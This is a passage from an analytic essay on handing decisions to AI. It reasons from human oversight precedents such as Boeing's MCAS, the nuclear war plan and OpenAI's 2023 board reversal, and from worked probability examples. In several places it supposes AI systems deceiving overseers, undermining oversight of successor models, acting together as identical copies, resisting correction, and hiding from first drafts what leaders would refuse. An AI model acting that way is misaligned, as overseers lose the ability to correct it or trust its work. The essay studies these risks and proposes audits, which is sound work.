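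Repeatable tests look more promising. A company can give an AI model the same order a thousand times, changing one detail each time, and see how it responds. Nobody could have done this with General Power's planners and a presidential order. The company can also keep an old model and examine it again later with better tests. EleutherAI, a research group, found signs in Anthropic's published reports that newer tests uncover more misbehaviour in the same models. This is good evidence that testing improves and that the earlier tests missed things.

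Tests can also mislead people badly, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a hospital tool for predicting sepsis. It did well in its developer's tests, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but it missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. Even so, a failed test was apparently enough to make OpenAI shelve a model in September 2026, whereas no test of this kind could have stopped the war plan.

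A leader who doubts one AI can ask a rival company's model. That is cheaper and faster than anything Kennedy could have done, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Models make many of the same errors, and studies from 2025 found that the overlap grew as models became more accurate. Nothing in the 2026 evidence suggests this has changed. A rival model would be more useful for detecting deliberate deception, which it might not take part in, than for catching a mistake that both models learned from similar data.

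The leaders of AI companies also presumably know much more about AI than Kennedy knew about nuclear targeting. They know which tests to ask for and how a developer could cheat on them. But the FAA's engineers were experts on aircraft, and they still misunderstood MCAS because they lacked information about it. Knowing how to train a model also does not qualify someone to judge a treaty it has drafted. And this expertise may not last. A commenter on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argued that people can judge hard work because they have done similar work themselves, and that they tend to hand over the expensive decisions first, the ones that built their judgment.

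On the evidence so far, speed and shared errors are the best-established dangers, and repeatable testing is the best-established advantage. The dangers are growing as companies use more AI, but testing helps only if somebody pays for it and acts on the results.

### Why shareholders sleep at night

A commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* objected that shareholders already depend on people they barely supervise. If the employees of every company and government acted together, they could take everything the shareholders own. Arguably this describes the world today, but it would be odd to say that shareholders have handed over control. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* similarly argues that, in management, whether delegating to an AI agent is wise or reckless depends on the task, the controls and who remains accountable.

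The objection is right that dependence alone does not amount to losing control. But shareholders are protected because employees want different things and need their wages, and because a large conspiracy among them would probably leak. In November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's employees did want the same thing, they reversed a valid decision by the board within five days. The board still had the same legal rights, but it had lost the protection of a divided workforce.

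A workforce of copies of one model might never be divided in this way. If the model has a bad disposition, every copy probably has it, and they could all act on it without conspiring. The commenter similarly concluded that it matters whether people rely on one AI or on many competing ones. Human employees also protect outsiders from their bosses. Kulveit and colleagues note that soldiers and officials can question or refuse orders, which gives even autocrats some reason for restraint. An obedient AI, perfectly loyal to the person in charge, would remove that reason.

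### Signing, harm and recovery

An argument about deference can combine three separate claims: that people will approve what AI decides, that the results will be bad, and that nobody will be able to take back control. LessWrong's *Handoff* (2026), a short reference page, likewise lists human scrutiny of AI decisions and the reversibility of a handoff as separate dimensions.

| Case | Did the experts in effect decide? | Results | Did the approver recover control? |
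|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance court | The facts, yes; the scope of orders, less so | Unjustified surveillance of Page; typical harm unknown | In part |
| FAA and Boeing | Yes, for MCAS | 346 deaths, within a very good overall safety record | Yes, after 20 months |
| Bank supervisors | Yes, for most loans | Too little capital | In part |
| Interest rate committees | No | Large forecast errors, no worse than outsiders' | Mostly never lost it |
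| Nuclear war plan | Largely, for about 25 years | Far more weapons than needed; never used | Largely, by 1991 |
| Targeting software | Yes for Patriot; disputed for Gaza | Three airmen killed, but no damage from enemy missiles | Yes for Patriot, at the cost of its defences |
| AI-written code | Increasingly | No visible rise in faults | Nobody has tried |

The cases support the first claim fairly well. In most of them, experts effectively made important decisions for long periods, under approvers who were neither stupid nor lazy. The main exception is interest rate committees, which made frequent decisions with public data and visible results. An AI company's leaders may have those advantages when they approve a product, but probably not when they approve a plan for training the next model.

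Support for the second claim is mixed. Some of the precedents ended terribly, but delegated certification also accompanied the safest years in the history of airline travel. The results depended on how closely the experts' aims matched the approver's and on whether errors came to light. The Boeing case provides no evidence about AI systems' goals, so a forecaster who expects those goals to be badly mistaken needs evidence about the systems themselves.

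In the human cases, overseers regained at least some control whenever they had clearly lost it and tried hard to get it back, but they had other people who could do the work. The FAA could send its own engineers to study MCAS, and Miller could find analysts who understood targeting. With AI, there might be nobody to take over, because Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace. The planners in Omaha ignored or evaded instructions for years, but none of the experts openly defied an order to stop, so these cases offer no close precedent for an AI that resisted correction.

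The record is also biased towards cases in which overseers regained control. Historians know that presidents had lost control of the war plan because Miller eventually got hold of the plan. If overseers had lost control somewhere and never found out, no history would include the case.

Recovery may also have to happen faster with AI. EleutherAI's mathematical model divides the AI labour that builds new AI into work that helps people oversee the next generation and work that undermines this oversight. In the typical bad outcome, the undermining share reaches 20% when AI contributes ten times as much as people do, about 1.4 years after the two contributions were equal. There is no single moment of handoff, and although observable misbehaviour usually rises too, every good outcome has a bad one that looks almost the same at first. The model relies on several uncertain guesses, and it assumes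 that AIs pass on all misbehaviour to their successors, which EleutherAI says is not true today. Still, correcting the war plan took about 30 years, and in the model people would have less than two.

Some invented numbers show why the three claims need separate estimates. Suppose a forecaster gives signing a probability of 80%. If people sign, she gives bad results 30%, and if the results are bad, she gives permanent loss of control 20%. The probability of all three is

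0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 ≈ 5%

If she raises the first number to 95% because of the human cases, the total rises only to about 6%. If she instead raises the last number from 20% to 60%, the total triples to about 14%. The precedents are therefore mostly evidence about the first number, which affects the total least, and she learns very little from them about the last number, which could change it most.

### Estimating a rate from famous cases

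The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong responded to Hanson's hypothetical twelve-year-old monarch with historical cases. Edward V of England lost his throne to his protector, who became Richard III. A chief minister removed Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, after 36 days. A reader replied that the list suffered from an obvious selection bias. Ministers and generals have also overthrown many adult kings. To learn whether a gap in ability makes advisers more dangerous, we would need to compare how often child and adult rulers were overthrown.

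The same problem affects any forecast that relies on the 737 MAX or the war plan. Suppose a forecaster wants to know how often oversight becomes nominal when experts know far more than the approver. For simplicity, she considers only two possible rates, 60% and 20%, and thinks them equally likely. Her evidence is that oversight became nominal in three of five cases. Both the rates and the evidence are invented.

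If she drew the five cases at random, the probability of this result is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² ≈ 35% if the true rate is 60%

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² ≈ 5% if the true rate is 20%

The 10 is the number of ways to pick three cases out of five. The result is almost seven times as likely under the higher rate, so her probability for that rate should rise from 50% to

0.35 / (0.35 + 0.05) ≈ 87%

Now suppose that she set out to study three well-known failures and two well-known successes. With thousands of institutions to choose from, she would have found them under either rate, so the probability of her evidence is 100% in both cases. Her estimate should stay at 50%, because she has learned nothing about how often oversight fails, even though she has read the same number of case studies with the same results.

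Even hand-picked cases can show how oversight fails. A reader might notice that approvers who had their own data kept more influence than those who didn't, and then check whether an AI company's directors have data of their own. This inference also needs care, because whoever chose the cases may have picked ones that fit a good story.

Some of the human evidence comes closer to a representative sample. The European Central Bank reviewed the models of the euro area's biggest banks whether or not a bank was in trouble, and interest rate committees publish minutes in good years and bad. The study of the software firm covered all of the firm's pull requests. But each source covers only one kind of institution, and a forecaster would still have to adjust for how fast AI staff work and how alike they are.

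An AI company could produce much better evidence about itself. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. An outside auditor could also pick a hundred important decisions at random each quarter and compare the AI's first draft with what the leaders approved. The auditor needs the first drafts because an AI that has learned what its leaders refuse will leave those things out of the final version. The auditor could then give the same model the same problem, tell it that different people will decide, and see whether the proposal changes.
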